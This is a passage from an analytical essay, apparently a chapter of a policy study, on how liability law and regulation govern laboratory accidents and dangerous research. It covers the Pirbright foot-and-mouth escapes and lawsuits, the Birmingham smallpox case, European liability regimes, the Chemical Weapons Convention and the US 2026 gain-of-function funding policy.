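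Even if the ordinance is issued, the cover it requires may not match the size of the danger, because the amount would depend partly on what insurers are willing to sell. Section 36 requires the ministry to take account of the highest sums available in the insurance market when it revises the amount.

A government can simply choose a minimum amount of insurance, as Austria did. Its statute, as published by the legal database JUSLINE, requires at least €4,069,700 per claim for work at the highest safety level or for large releases, and at least €712,200 for a less demanding category. It too exempts laboratories run by the federal government or a state. These sums have applied since 2002 and look easy to insure, but €4 million would cover little of the damage from an outbreak.

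### How the Constitutional Court dealt with uncertainty

In 2005 the state government of Saxony-Anhalt challenged parts of the German act, mainly the public register of fields where people grow or test modified crops, and section 36a, which concerns neighbouring farms. If pollen from a modified crop reaches a neighbour's field and he can no longer sell his harvest as organic, section 36a treats that as substantial interference with his property, which can entitle him to compensation. If several farms could be the source and nobody can tell which, each is responsible.

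Saxony-Anhalt argued that the threat of such claims would deter universities from testing modified plants outdoors, and that the register would help vandals find the fields.

In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 24 November 2010* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld all the provisions. It started from the fact that scientists had not settled the long-term effects of genetic engineering. Modified organisms might reproduce and spread once outdoors, and the effects might be irreversible. The court held that the legislature has a particular duty of care in that situation, and that the constitution also requires it to protect natural resources for future generations.

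The court then asked whether the register was proportionate. It found that the register could help officials watch for long-term or unforeseen effects and help neighbours protect their crops. It accepted that publishing the data on the internet seriously interfered with farmers' privacy. But the farmers had made observation necessary by doing something that might considerably affect other people, and the public part of the register left out their names.

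This argument differs from the economists'. Shavell would ask how likely the harm is and whether the person responsible could pay for it. The court allowed the legislature to act while the likelihood was still unknown, because the damage might be permanent by the time there was proof. But the court did not specify how much precaution is enough. Parliament had already chosen strict rules, so the court had to decide only whether they went too far. The case also mainly concerned crops in open fields, which are more likely to spread than organisms in a sealed laboratory.

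### Switzerland makes public laboratories liable too

Switzerland regulates modified organisms and natural pathogens under separate acts. Article 30 of the *Federal Act of 21 March 2003 on Non-Human Gene Technology* (2003) applies to anyone who needs a permit, or must notify the authorities, before handling modified organisms in a closed system. That person is liable for any damage the genetic modification causes during the handling, even if no one was careless.

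The damage must come from the organism's new properties, from its reproduction or modification, or from the spread of its modified genes. The last covers cases where the organism dies out but has passed its new gene to another, as the scientists at Asilomar had feared. The laboratory has much the same legal defences as one that handles natural pathogens.

Article 30 sets no maximum liability, so a Swiss laboratory could owe more than €85 million without having done anything wrong. Unlike Germany, Switzerland also put its insurance duty into effect. If damage exceeds the required 20 million francs of cover, victims depend on the laboratory's own assets for the rest.

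The federal government, the cantons and the municipalities are liable on the same terms. A public body can usually raise more money than a biotechnology start-up, so someone harmed by a cantonal laboratory is more likely to receive full compensation. It is less clear that liability makes the laboratory more careful, because the money may come from taxpayers rather than the research budget unless the canton charges the laboratory for its accidents.

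### New Zealand ties liability to breaking the rules

New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act of 1996 required official approval to import, develop or release any new organism. The government later spent about two years considering who should pay for harm. Smyth and Kershen (2006), in *Agricultural Biotechnology*, list five official documents on the question, dated between 2001 and 2003.

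The Royal Commission on Genetic Modification, which reported in 2001, was not persuaded that the technology differed enough from others to need special remedies. But in a May 2002 paper, the Law Commission, an official body that advises on legal reform, doubted that the existing rules would compensate everyone harmed, since harm from a modified organism might appear late, be hard to trace, or cost more than the person responsible could pay.

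In 2003 New Zealand's parliament amended the 1996 act so that anyone who breaks the rules on new organisms is liable for the resulting harm, even without intent or carelessness. A laboratory that keeps to the terms of its approval does not face this liability, though a victim can still sue it for negligence or under another ordinary rule. The change matters most for property damage, because a state scheme already compensates most accidental injuries and bars lawsuits over them.

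### What did liability add to a permit?

| Country | Control before the work starts | Who pays even if nobody was careless |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Notification, with consent for the two riskier classes | Nobody, under the rules for genetic work |
| Germany | Notification or permit, depending on the safety level | The operator, up to €85 million |
| Switzerland | Notification or permit | Whoever needed the permit or had to notify, except after force majeure or gross misconduct by others |
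| New Zealand | Approval | Someone who broke the act and so caused the harm |

The four regimes differ most when an approved experiment goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw. A permit can only guard against dangers officials know about. In Britain and New Zealand, a laboratory that followed the rules and took reasonable care would probably owe nothing, and the loss would stay with the victims or the state. In Germany and Switzerland, the laboratory is liable for the loss.

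Although a laboratory cannot take precautions against a danger nobody has imagined, strict liability gives it a reason to look for such dangers before it starts work, and to stop if an early result is worrying, even if its permit lets it continue. New Zealand's rule gives laboratories a stronger reason to obey the terms of an approval than to look for dangers those terms do not cover.

Strict liability adds much less where the harm would be very large. The money available under Germany's cap and the limited cover in Switzerland and Austria would pay for a few injuries or some ruined herds, but not for an epidemic. For experiments that could do that much harm, all these countries depend on the permit.

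None of the four countries has a well-documented case in which a laboratory paid an outsider for harm from contained genetic work. GDV's letter is the most direct evidence, but it is weak, because insurers do not record genetic laboratories separately and most German ones are public bodies that may carry no insurance. The most likely explanation is that serious accidents have been rare. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic relaxed their rules as experience grew, which supports this. Some victims may also never have learned what made them ill.

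## What happened when organisms escaped and victims sued?

There have been almost no lawsuits over genetic laboratories, so the best evidence on liability comes from laboratories that work with natural viruses. In Britain, farmers who lost their animals after a laboratory escape have received full compensation, and the husband of a woman who died of smallpox received £25,000. But the courts have refused to compensate businesses that lost trade because of an outbreak, and those losses can be much larger.

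### The auctioneers who lost their markets

In late 1959 or early 1960, cattle near the foot-and-mouth research institute at Pirbright caught the disease. The Ministry of Agriculture closed the cattle markets at Guildford and Farnham. Weller & Co, auctioneers at both, sued the institute for lost profits (The Dairy Site, *FMD outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent*, 2007).

The judge, Widgery, decided the case in 1965 on a preliminary point of law. He assumed that the virus had escaped through the institute's carelessness, and asked whether the auctioneers would have a claim even then. They argued that they would, because anyone running the institute could have foreseen that an escape would close the markets.

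Widgery agreed that such losses were foreseeable but held that this was not enough. A laboratory has to take care because its virus might injure people or property, so it owes that duty only to those who might suffer such an injury. The institute therefore owed a duty to the owners of nearby cattle but not to the auctioneers, who owned none. Their lost commission was pure economic loss, meaning lost income that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own person or property.

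The auctioneers also relied on *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case that makes an occupier strictly liable when something dangerous escapes from his land. But Widgery confined the rule to "proximate and direct consequences", according to the summary of *Weller & Co., and Whitehead, Whitehead, Hewett & Lee v. Foot and Mouth Disease* (1965) in Lloyd's Law Reports. Under strict liability, the auctioneers would not have had to prove that the institute was careless, but the rule excluded the same losses as negligence did.

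### How the virus left Pirbright in 2007

Foot-and-mouth disease broke out near Pirbright again in August 2007. By then two organisations were using the virus on the site. The Institute for Animal Health, a government-funded research body, did small experiments with it, while Merial, a private company, grew it in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine.

The strain in the sick cattle was one that both organisations had been using and that scientists did not believe was circulating in nature. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, set out the most likely route:

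1. Merial disinfected its liquid waste with chemicals, but some live virus probably survived.
2. The waste flowed into old drains that also served the institute, on its way to a treatment plant that should have killed the rest.
3. The drains leaked virus into the surrounding soil.
4. Contractors' vehicles picked up the virus and carried it towards the first infected farm.

Spratt stressed that nobody had proved this. The genetic sequence of the outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five positions and from the institute's at six, too small a difference to identify the source.

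The people running the site already knew about the danger. Officials treated the drains as part of the containment because live virus might enter them. The institute, Merial and the environment department, Defra, had talked for several years about replacing the pipes but had not found the money. Merial's site director agreed that the company's waste probably contained live virus, but the institute's safety officer did not appear to know this.

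The outbreak infected animals on eight farms. The government banned livestock movements across Great Britain, and the European Union restricted exports until 31 December. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a review for the prime minister, reports that Defra estimated its own costs at £47 million and the British livestock industry's at £100 million. These figures exclude losses in the rest of the economy.

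On 19 November 2007, a faulty valve at Merial's plant again released live virus into the drains. This time the virus stayed on the site, because the government had required better drains as a condition of Merial's new licence. The farmers' solicitors had sent their first letter threatening to sue only a week earlier, so the licence condition, rather than the lawsuit, had led to the repairs. But the same department had licensed work at the site while the old drains were leaking, so state control worked well only after the first accident had exposed the problem.

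### Seven farmers win and seven lose

In October 2008, 14 livestock farmers sued the institute, Merial and Defra, with support from the National Farmers' Union. Seven had lost animals when the government slaughtered livestock that was infected or suspected of infection. The other seven had healthy animals but could not move or export them.

In August 2008 the two laboratories had offered to compensate the first seven claimants in full, without admitting liability. Each defendant thought any blame lay with one of the others. The farmers refused the offer because they wanted an admission. The farmers settled on 20 February 2009, the last working day before the hearing, when the laboratories paid everything they had claimed. In *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, the judge, Tugendhat (2009), thought they might have received more than a court would have awarded. He still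 ordered them to pay some of the laboratories' legal costs, because the settlement was no better than the offer they had turned down.

The settlement also spared the farmers from having to prove which laboratory had released the virus. Nobody knew, but the institute and Merial had offered to be jointly responsible for the damages. If the laboratories had refused to cooperate, each could have blamed the other, even under strict liability.

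In March 2009 Tugendhat dismissed the claims of the seven farmers with healthy animals, without a trial. According to Old Square Chambers (2009), whose barristers represented the institute, he reasoned that much of the loss was pure economic loss, such as income from animals that the farmers could not sell. Earlier claimants had lost even though they had a contract with someone whose property was damaged, and these farmers had no such contract.

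Some of the farmers' animals grew too fat or too thin because they could not go to market, and others became unwell in crowded or unsuitable conditions. Tugendhat accepted that this might count as physical damage, but he held that it was too indirect because government restrictions had caused it and the virus had not reached these animals. If the farmers could claim for the effects of the restrictions, he saw no principle that would exclude hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers.

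The judge rejected the claims under *Rylands v Fletcher* and private nuisance, which protects the use of land, for similar reasons. Claimants could not avoid the limits on negligence by bringing the same complaint under another tort.

In FarmingUK's *United Kingdom-Landmark court decision*, Tim Russ, an agricultural lawyer, criticised the ruling as "a pure policy decision" that protected the government from large claims. In 1965 Widgery had said in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* that the size of the consequences "must not be allowed to deprive the plaintiffs of their rights". But policy did matter by 2009, when Tugendhat treated the danger of unlimited liability to an unknown number of people as the purpose of the rule.

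There are good reasons for some limit. When a market closes, its customers may go elsewhere, so one auctioneer's loss is partly another's gain. Thousands of small claims would also be expensive to settle. But the first reason is weak for the Pirbright farmers. The restrictions covered all of Great Britain, so few British competitors could gain from them, and the extra feed and the animals' poor condition were real losses. A legislature could have allowed claims by livestock farmers but not by hauliers, but judges are understandably reluctant to draw such a line themselves.

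The losing farmers did not appeal. Tugendhat ordered them to make interim payments of £820,000 towards the three defendants' legal costs. Few farmers could have risked such a bill without their union's support.

### How much of the loss did the laboratories bear?

The settlement is confidential, so any estimate of the laboratories' share depends on a guess. Suppose they paid an average of £1 million to each of the seven farms. That is probably an overestimate, because Anderson describes an area with many small holdings, where a high proportion of livestock keepers had only one or two animals.

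| Who bore the loss | Amount | Share of £147 million |
|---|---|---|
| The two laboratories, on this assumption | £7 million | 5% |
| Defra | £47 million | 32% |
| Farmers and other livestock businesses | £93 million | 63% |

Other farms also lost animals and may have settled separately, but the laboratories would have had to pay £37 million to bear even a quarter of the loss. Defra licensed both laboratories, and if it therefore counts as a responsible body, the responsible bodies together bore about 37 percent of the loss. That October, the government announced support payments, which may have moved more of the loss from farmers to taxpayers.

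Laboratories that pay only a small share of the loss have less incentive to take care. Suppose, for illustration, that new drains would have cost £1 million. They would have been worth the money to society if they cut the chance of such an outbreak by at least 0.7 percentage points. Laboratories that expected to pay £7 million in damages would have needed a cut of about 14 points to justify the expense.

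The law excludes most of the harm from liability, so a rich laboratory has as little reason to be careful as one that could not pay. Compulsory insurance would not help, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes.

The laboratories had other reasons to be careful. Merial suspended vaccine production on 4 August 2007 and needed the government's permission to restart. For a company that makes its money from the vaccine, a long closure might matter more than £7 million in damages, but most of that pressure came from the need for a licence.

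### The state as funder, regulator and defendant

Defra licensed and inspected both laboratories and also paid for about 65 percent of the institute's work at Pirbright. Spratt thought people could see this as a conflict of interest. If an inspector demanded new drains, his own department might have to pay for them. Spratt recommended giving the job to a more independent body such as HSE. HSE, acting as Defra's agent, later prosecuted the institute, according to The Pirbright Institute.

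The farmers argued that Defra was negligent to license the laboratories because it knew the drains were faulty. Tugendhat never had to decide whether this was true. The seven farmers with healthy animals lost because of the type of damage they had suffered, and the others settled only with the laboratories.

A finding against Defra would probably not have changed its decisions much. Its most senior official, Helen Ghosh, told Anderson that discussions between the department's regulators and the laboratories would not have reached its management board, and damages cannot influence managers who do not know about the risk. Taxpayers would also have paid the damages, as they may have paid part of the institute's share of the settlement.

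No one was prosecuted for the outbreak either, although it cost £147 million. Surrey County Council considered prosecuting the laboratories for breaking their licence conditions, but it could not prove which of them was responsible, Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak* reported. In Country Life's *Foot & Mouth*, Peter Denard, a council trading standards manager, blamed this on the laboratories' shared facilities. The institute later paid a fine for the incidents of 2012 and 2013, which released no virus. Proof was not a problem in those cases because the institute had reported them itself.

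### Smallpox in Birmingham

On 24 August 1978, doctors diagnosed smallpox in Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham. She died on 11 September. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered. Shooter led the official inquiry, which was published as *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (1980).

The laboratory seemed the obvious source, because it kept the smallpox virus and Parker worked on the floor above. The last known natural case had occurred in Somalia in October 1977. But Shooter's group could not interview Parker or Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, because both had died. It considered five possible sources, including an infected monkey and virus left behind by a 1966 outbreak that affected 73 people. Investigators thought the first case in that outbreak was a photographer in Parker's department.

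The group could only suggest how the virus might have reached Parker. One possibility was that air had carried it through a service duct to a room where she made telephone calls.

HSE prosecuted the university under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. According to Hansard (1979), government lawyers advised against publishing Shooter's report while the prosecution was pending. Shooter had finished it in December 1978, but the public version did not appear until July 1980. The government sent advance copies to some recipients, but the delay still shows how a court case can slow the spread of safety lessons.

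In court, experts disputed the theory about the duct because it would have required 11,812 gallons of virus, far more than the laboratory produced, according to the Birmingham Post. The justices dismissed the case and did not publish their reasons. In a foreword to Shooter's report, the social services secretary, Patrick Jenkin, wrote that the route of infection remained unexplained. The university said the outcome showed that it was not at fault.

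Parker's trade union claimed damages in 1979, and her husband, Joseph, later received £25,000, though the payment did not establish how she caught the virus. A civil claim requires less proof than a prosecution, which may help to explain why the claim succeeded and the prosecution failed.

Few victims of a laboratory infection would have an easier case to prove than Parker. Her disease had probably disappeared everywhere else, she worked in the same building as the virus, and she had a union to help her. Even so, an official inquiry and a failed prosecution showed how little anyone could prove about how the virus reached her. The number of victims was small partly because health officials quickly traced, isolated and vaccinated her close contacts, and Shooter credited them with preventing a far wider spread.

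HSE could take the university to court. One MP pointed out in Hansard that it could not have prosecuted the institution if the laboratory had belonged to the National Health Service, because Crown immunity protected government premises.

### Claims over the origin of Covid-19

Immunity is a much larger obstacle when the defendant is a foreign state. In April 2020 Missouri sued China, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and other Chinese bodies in a US federal court. It alleged that they had let the new coronavirus spread, possibly after it escaped from the institute, hidden how contagious it was, and hoarded protective equipment. In one part of the claim, Missouri called the institute's research abnormally dangerous, the legal category that lawyers had warned scientists about at Asilomar.

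The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign states from most lawsuits in American courts. It makes exceptions for commercial activity and for some injuries that happen in the United States, but the injury exception does not cover claims about policy decisions that officials were free to make. In January 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that immunity barred the claims about the release and spread of the virus. It allowed only the claim about hoarding to continue, because trade in masks and other equipment is commercial.

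In March 2025 a federal judge ordered Chinese defendants to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. The defendants took no part in the case, so nobody challenged Missouri's evidence in court. The judgment did not decide where the virus came from. Missouri will struggle to collect the money, because US law protects most of a foreign state's property from seizure.

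Even without immunity, a claimant would have to prove that the pandemic began in a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies disagree about this, and an American court has no practical way to make Chinese institutions hand over samples or laboratory records. Proving a laboratory origin would settle much of causation, because later infections descend from the first outbreak. But the court would also need to know what the laboratory staff did wrong, unless it applied strict liability.

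### Why so few cases reach court

Escapes are more common than these lawsuits suggest. Foot-and-mouth virus escaped from European laboratories at least 13 times between 1960 and 1993. Some escapes probably did too little damage to justify a claim. Others may have ended in private settlements. The 2009 case also ended in one, and it would have left no public record if the farmers had accepted the first offer.

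The cases that become public are probably easier than most to trace to a laboratory. Foot-and-mouth disease was absent from Britain before the 2007 outbreak, and smallpox had almost certainly disappeared from nature, so a laboratory was suspected at once. Shavell's concern about victims who never sue therefore applies more strongly to common infections such as influenza than to the diseases in these British cases.

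Other laboratories also learned very little about reasonable care from the lawsuits. Widgery assumed carelessness without examining it, and Tugendhat dismissed the remaining claims before trial. Laboratories learned about the Pirbright drains from HSE, Spratt and Anderson, who had all reported before the farmers sued.

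## How do states control the most dangerous biological and chemical research?

For the most dangerous research, governments rely almost entirely on rules that apply before any harm occurs. A treaty limits how much nerve agent a country may make. American law makes it a crime to keep certain pathogens without registering, and since July 2026 the United States has refused to fund one category of pathogen experiments. A laboratory could avoid the NIH guidelines of 1976 by doing without federal money, and it can avoid the funding ban the same way. The treaty and the registration law apply regardless of who funds the work.

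### A limit on quantity for nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and now binds 193 countries. Under its general rule, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore store chlorine to treat water, but an army may not put it into shells.

Stricter rules apply to the chemicals listed in Schedule 1, which armies have used as weapons or could easily use, and which have little peaceful use. They include mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX. Countries may make or keep them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protective work such as testing gas masks.

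| Who makes Schedule 1 chemicals | Permitted purpose | Limit | International declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country as a whole | All four | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Yes |
| One "single small-scale facility" | All four | Within the national tonne, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres | Yes |
| One other approved facility | Protection | 10 kg a year | Yes |
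| Other approved facilities | Research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

A university chemist who makes 50 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical a year for medical research makes too little to be subject to international inspection. If she made the same amount to test protective clothing, she would need an approved facility. A country must declare a new facility 180 days before work starts there. It may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members of the treaty, after 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country.

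The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, so each member has to turn the treaty's prohibitions into criminal law. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires a licence to make or keep Schedule 1 chemicals and sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for possessing a chemical weapon.

Limiting how much of a toxic chemical a laboratory may hold limits the harm an accident can do. A release of 100 grams of a nerve agent could still kill people, but a laboratory that holds 100 grams cannot release more, and the chemical does not multiply once it is outside. The same approach would fail for a contagious virus, because one infected worker could start an epidemic. Governments that want to control dangerous biology therefore have to decide who may handle a pathogen, where, and for which experiments.

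Lists also go out of date. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed and which Schedule 1 did not cover. The attack broke the treaty's general rule, but the Schedule 1 limits on research did not apply to these chemicals until 2020, when the members' decision to add them to the list took effect.

### Registration and vetting for dangerous pathogens

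In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection. Owning them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud in how he placed the order. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that required laboratories to register if they sent or received certain "select agents", but not if they only kept them.

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The government had no complete list of the laboratories that held anthrax. Congress quickly made it a crime to possess dangerous agents without a peaceful purpose, and in 2002 extended registration to everyone who keeps or uses a select agent. The programme, which two federal departments run together, works as follows:

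1. A laboratory applies to register, naming its agents, rooms, staff and planned work. It needs a responsible official and written plans for security, safety and emergencies. Registration lasts at most three years.
2. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The law excludes fugitives, users of illegal drugs and people convicted of serious crimes, among others.
3. Inspectors visit before the laboratory can register or renew, and may also arrive unannounced.
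4. The laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately.
5. Someone who keeps a select agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years. Registered laboratories that break the rules face fines of hundreds of thousands of dollars per violation.

Scientists need separate approval for two kinds of experiment. One is giving a select agent resistance to a drug that doctors or vets use against it, and the other is using genetic engineering to make certain very potent toxins. Both resemble work that Paul Berg's committee asked fellow scientists to stop in 1974, about thirty years before approval became a legal requirement.

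A background check can clear an expert who has no criminal record but later misuses dangerous agents. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from such a person, Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to assess whether each employee is suitable and keep monitoring them after granting access.

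The select agent programme is unusual because private companies have to register too. The United States has no general law on laboratory safety that carries penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), and the select agent rules are only a partial exception because they apply only to listed agents, which do not include the virus that causes Covid-19.

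### The bird flu experiments and the first funding pause

A laboratory with vetted staff and good locks can still propose an experiment that nobody should do. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin separately made airborne strains of H5N1 bird flu. NIH had helped fund both projects, but the public argument about risk began only when the teams tried to publish.

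That December, a federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to a voluntary pause, which lasted about a year. The board withdrew its objection after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in 2012. In a rare attempt to require a permit for publishing a finding, the Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and made him apply for a licence before sending it abroad. A Dutch court upheld this in 2013, although an appeal court later set the ruling aside on procedural grounds.

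The American government wrote policies in 2012 and 2014 for "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm. The policies covered 15 agents and toxins and seven kinds of experiment.

In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories made several mistakes. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handled anthrax that colleagues wrongly believed they had killed, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. In October the government announced its funding pause for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

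The effect of the pause depended on who decided which experiments met the definition. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) reports that critics complained NIH kept funding work with SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause. NIH has maintained that this work did not meet the definition.

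### Review by the people who pay

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a new framework. If a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, the agency considering the grant had to refer it to a departmental panel, which weighed the risks and benefits before the agency could fund the work.

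The panel could review only what the agencies sent it. Britschgi reports that the panel reviewed a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to Becker's Hospital Review. GAO asked HHS to define more clearly what triggers a review. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that HHS had not done so by December 2025.

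Erwin Chargaff saw this conflict of interest in NIH's role in 1976. An agency that has picked a project for its scientific promise has little reason to refer it to a panel that might stop it. The agency also would not have to pay for the damage if the research caused an epidemic, so the threat of liability doesn't push it to refer doubtful cases either.

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) merged the rules on dual use research and on enhanced pathogens. The merged rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities spent a year preparing for them. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required OSTP to revise or replace the rules within 120 days. The order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and to suspend it in the United States until new rules were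 ready.

NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. In June, NIH (2025) told grant-holders to search their own projects for it by the end of the month. NIH then suspended funding for 40 projects. ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, wrote on behalf of 40 organisations that NIH had halted research essential to public health. Critics of gain-of-function work also objected, according to Britschgi, because the suspended projects included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi. Almost none involved virology, and one of those critics, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report the projects they managed.

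Both complaints could be right. Officials who apply a broad definition in a hurry can flag harmless projects and miss dangerous ones, especially if the people who know the projects best want them to continue.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

OSTP missed its deadline by more than ten months. In a policy dated 20 July 2026 and released eight days later, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called this the first explicit prohibition.

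An experiment is dangerous under the policy if it meets two tests. It must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as overwhelmed hospitals or heavy losses of trade. It must also aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening useful immunity, or a vaccine, against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
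- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or re-creating an agent that has died out or been eradicated.

Earlier policies on dual use research applied to listed pathogens. The new policy applies to any biological agent, including microbes that spoil food or damage equipment. A study of whether a wheat fungus could adapt to barley might be covered if experts thought the result could seriously harm farming.

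Agencies also may not fund life sciences research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by institutions or people of concern. Before funding other foreign projects that could pose a threat, they must check that the laboratory meets American safety standards.

### The new review and its penalties

Between prohibited research and ordinary research, the policy puts "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after a review. A proposal goes through these steps:

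1. The lead researcher decides whether the project could lead to any of the seven outcomes and signs a statement. An official at the institution certifies the application.
2. If the answer is yes or maybe, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five experts weigh the risks and benefits before applying.
3. If an agency wants to fund the project, they write a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments so that none of them becomes dangerous gain-of-function research.
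4. A single independent third-party review body for the whole government studies the proposal and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The agency then decides.
5. The institutional committee checks the project at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

The review body is meant to remove the conflict of interest in the 2017 framework. Its members must include specialists in biosafety, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security, and none may have a conflict of interest. It may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work raised no concern, which makes it harder for a laboratory to avoid review by failing to report a concern. The body will not be fully independent, because the funding agencies set it up and some members will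 be officials. A Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a similar board by law.

The main penalty is loss of funding. An agency can withdraw grants immediately and bar a researcher or an entire institution from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. If a university receives $500 million a year in such funding, a five-year ban would cost it $2.5 billion, and the government would not have to show that anything had escaped. Few victims of an accident could recover as much in court. But such a ban would also stop cancer research at the same university, so agencies may hesitate to impose it.

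The policy's contract terms also treat compliance as material to the government's decision to pay. An institution that falsely certifies compliance could therefore face a claim under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. That act makes people who knowingly defraud the government repay three times its loss, plus penalties. It also lets an employee sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which gives the people who know most about an experiment a reason to expose a false statement.

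### Private research, mirror organisms and computer models

The prohibition does not cover privately funded research. A university that takes federal life sciences funds must report privately funded work of this kind once a year, but the policy only encourages it to stop the work. An institution without federal funds is "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, and ignoring them may count against it if it later applies for federal funds. The government acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new law, and has asked a working group to consider one.

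This gap matters for mirror organisms, which the policy includes in a footnote. The proteins and DNA of every known living thing are built from molecules with a particular handedness, like gloves that all fit the same hand. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the mirror images of those molecules. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human, animal and plant defences might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it might spread without natural predators. They proposed that nobody should create one unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

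The government thus restricted an organism before it existed, as scientists had done with certain recombinant bacteria in 1974. The case for acting early is stronger here, because a self-sustaining mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall and no payment could repair the damage. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against gain-of-function research, called the footnote "excellent" in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. But it is a weak basis for a ban, because the policy does not define a mirror organism or explain how to treat the steps that might lead to one. Those steps include making mirror-image proteins, some of which could be useful as drugs. The policy also does not bar a company from continuing such work with its own money.

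Purely computational research remains eligible for funding, even if it designs new biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes making the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that OSTP will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and artificial intelligence. Separating design from production makes sense if the danger is an escape, because a design alone cannot infect anyone. It protects less well against misuse, since someone else could use the design to make the agent.

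### Waiting for the detailed rules

Agencies had to publish guidance under the policy, but one section gave them 180 days and another gave them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adopted the shorter period, which ended in November 2026. The review body was due in October. On 3 September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the agency's own requirements as pending, and the projects NIH had flagged in 2025 were still on hold.

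Meanwhile, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines it first issued in 1976. The draft would extend them from recombinant DNA to all research with biohazards, including natural pathogens, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). It would still bind only institutions that take NIH money. Donald Fredrickson made the original guidelines a condition of funding because that was quicker than passing a law, and the United States still controls most dangerous biology this way.

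### What scientists object to

ASM (2026) argues that the definitions are broad, that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is unclear, and that the penalties are high. The policy's wording supports the complaint. It defines research as having the "potential" for an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, but it does not define the "substantial risk" that makes research dangerous. Two honest committees could therefore put the same experiment in different categories, one of which is banned.

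A footnote adds to the uncertainty by telling readers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so whether an experiment is prohibited may depend partly on how useful someone expects it to be. With five years of funding at stake, a cautious university will probably drop some experiments that the review body would have approved.

RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria, which would help laboratories predict agencies' decisions. But precise criteria can also make it easier to design research that avoids oversight, which is one reason the government moved away from lists.

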